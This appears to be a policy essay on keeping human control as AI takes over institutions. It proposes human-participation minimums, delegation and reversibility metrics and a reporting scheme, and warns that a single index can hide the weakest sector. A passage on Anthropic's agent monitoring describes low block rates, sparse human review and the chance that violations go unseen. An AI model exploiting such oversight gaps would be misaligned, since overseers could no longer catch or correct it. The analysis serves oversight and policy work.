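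Monitoring AI research requires both capability tests and delegation figures. Progress in unreleased models shows how fast capabilities are growing, while the share of research that AI leads shows whether people still direct the work. Police forces and armies also require both, because a government could stop depending on human officers and soldiers as soon as capable replacements exist, before it has deployed many of them. A capability test could trigger a public debate about which of these jobs AI may take over, and delegation figures could then show whether the government has kept to what was decided.

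### Requiring a minimum of human participation

Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in the groups able to decide an outcome, in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The minimum would depend on what each area needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* makes a related proposal for a US federal law that would keep decisions involving AI under identifiable human control.

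A rule requiring at least two people on a five-member board would still let three AI members pass anything by majority. A better rule would ensure that AI members can't win a vote by themselves, which would limit them to two seats on that board. Neither rule prevents AI from choosing which options the board votes on, so the human members would also need their own staff or a right to add proposals.

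For functions that don't use votes, the minimum could be a share of decisions, but this can be expensive and lead to more mistakes. Suppose a bank makes a million lending decisions a year, each costing £12 if a person decides and 50p if AI does. Full automation would cost £500,000, while requiring people to decide at least 20% of cases would raise that to £2.8 million. If people get 3% of cases wrong and AI gets 1% wrong, the rule would also cause 4,000 extra mistakes a year.

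In return, the bank would keep a group of lenders in regular practice who could check the AI system's work and take over if it failed. Whether that is worth £2.3 million and 4,000 mistakes is debatable. A smaller minimum might preserve most of the benefit. People could also decide cases in parallel with the AI system for training, and the bank would use whichever decision was better supported.

Market competition makes the rule hard to sustain. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers who give in to the pressure to reduce human involvement to displace those who resist it. A bank that kept 20% of decisions for people would lose customers to cheaper rivals unless the rule covered all of them, including foreign lenders and new firms. Even people who want to slow down can find it difficult. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports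 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow its progress in September, in the same weeks that METR was finding that the company had sped up.

Participation rules are much easier to keep in courts, parliaments and tax offices because these institutions have no direct competitors. A country will not lose taxpayers just because its tax office costs slightly more to run. These institutions are also among those where people most need a say, so they are a sensible place to begin.

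Armies are the hardest case, since neither side wants to be slower than the other. An arms control agreement could set a common minimum, but each country would have to check that the others complied. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a 1987 treaty used neutron measurements to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. The paper notes that no comparable test exists for AI. An inspector might confirm that an officer sits at the console, but not whether that officer would ever reject a target.

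### Existing dashboards

*Tracking AI Influence* is a public website that gathers indicators of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and society, along with news about gradual disempowerment. It could help people notice a trend, but nobody has a duty to respond when one of its indicators rises.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers a single company in more depth. It reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people and software oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. To measure AI's share of the research, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then rated how far AI had automated each category, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, with a separate Claude model as judge.

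People review very little of this activity. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August 2026, and that an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Software also flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers. A low blocking rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate, because the agents may rarely break the rules or the monitor may miss violations. To show which, Anthropic would need to publish how many planted violations the monitor catches.

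Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and verify these figures, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. That would be a large improvement on self-reporting. But Bot Mutiny notes that during METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. Evaluators may be unable to complete the most important checks if their access depends on the company's goodwill.

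### A minimal reporting scheme

Governments could start with four figures for each important function, such as deciding disability claims or controlling a region's water pumps. The trigger values below are only examples.

| Figure | What the operator reports | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation rate | Share of decisions AI makes, separately for low, medium and high stakes | AI makes over 10% of high-stakes decisions |
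| Quality of review | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and time spent per case | Reviewers catch fewer than half |
| Reversibility | Tested time to restore normal service without the AI | More than three months |
| Supplier concentration | Which underlying model each function uses, and how many people it serves | Fewer than three effective models in a sector |

In an interview with RAND, Boudreaux also recommends tracking whether an AI system has authority over one task or many. Regulators could work this out from the same returns by counting the functions each system serves.

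Financial, energy and water regulators could collect the figures in their own sectors, since they already inspect the operators. State auditors could collect them for tax and benefits offices, and a parliamentary committee with security clearance could receive the figures for the army and police. AI companies would report to a government body with the power to see unredacted data. No single operator can calculate supplier concentration, so a national statistics office would have to combine the operators' figures.

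To limit the work, the scheme could cover only functions that serve more than, say, 100,000 people, plus smaller ones that could cause deaths if they failed. Operators could reasonably report the delegation rate every quarter, because they can take it from their logs. Tests of review and reversibility need staff time, so once a year may be enough unless the delegation rate rises sharply.

The figures are most useful in combination. An office with a delegation rate of 30% deserves more attention than one with a rate of 80% if the first office's reviewers catch one error in ten and it would need two years to return to manual work, while the second could return within a week.

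### How one index can hide the worst sector

Newspapers and ministers may prefer one number for the whole country. Suppose a statistics office gives five sectors a control score from 0 to 100, where 100 means people are fully able to direct the work and take it back.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | 80 | 90 |
| Health | 80 | 90 |
| Water | 80 | 90 |
| Banking | 80 | 90 |
| Police | 10 | 5 |
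| Average | 66 | 73 |

The average improves by seven points while control of the police, which was already very weak, falls by half. A government that no longer needed human police officers could use force against people who tried to defend their influence in the other four sectors. Giving the police more weight in the average would help, but officials would have to agree on the weight, and a government that wanted to automate its police could argue for a smaller one.

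A geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, is more sensitive to low values. The United Nations adopted it for the Human Development Index in 2010, partly so that a good result in one area would compensate less for a bad one in another. In this example the geometric mean correctly falls, from 53 to 50, but few readers would guess from a three-point drop that the police were almost out of human control.

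A single index can hide problems within a sector in the same way. If an agency improves its supplier diversity while its last experienced caseworkers retire, the two changes could cancel out in the index. It would be safer to attach triggers to each figure in each sector and to identify the lowest-scoring sector in any national summary.
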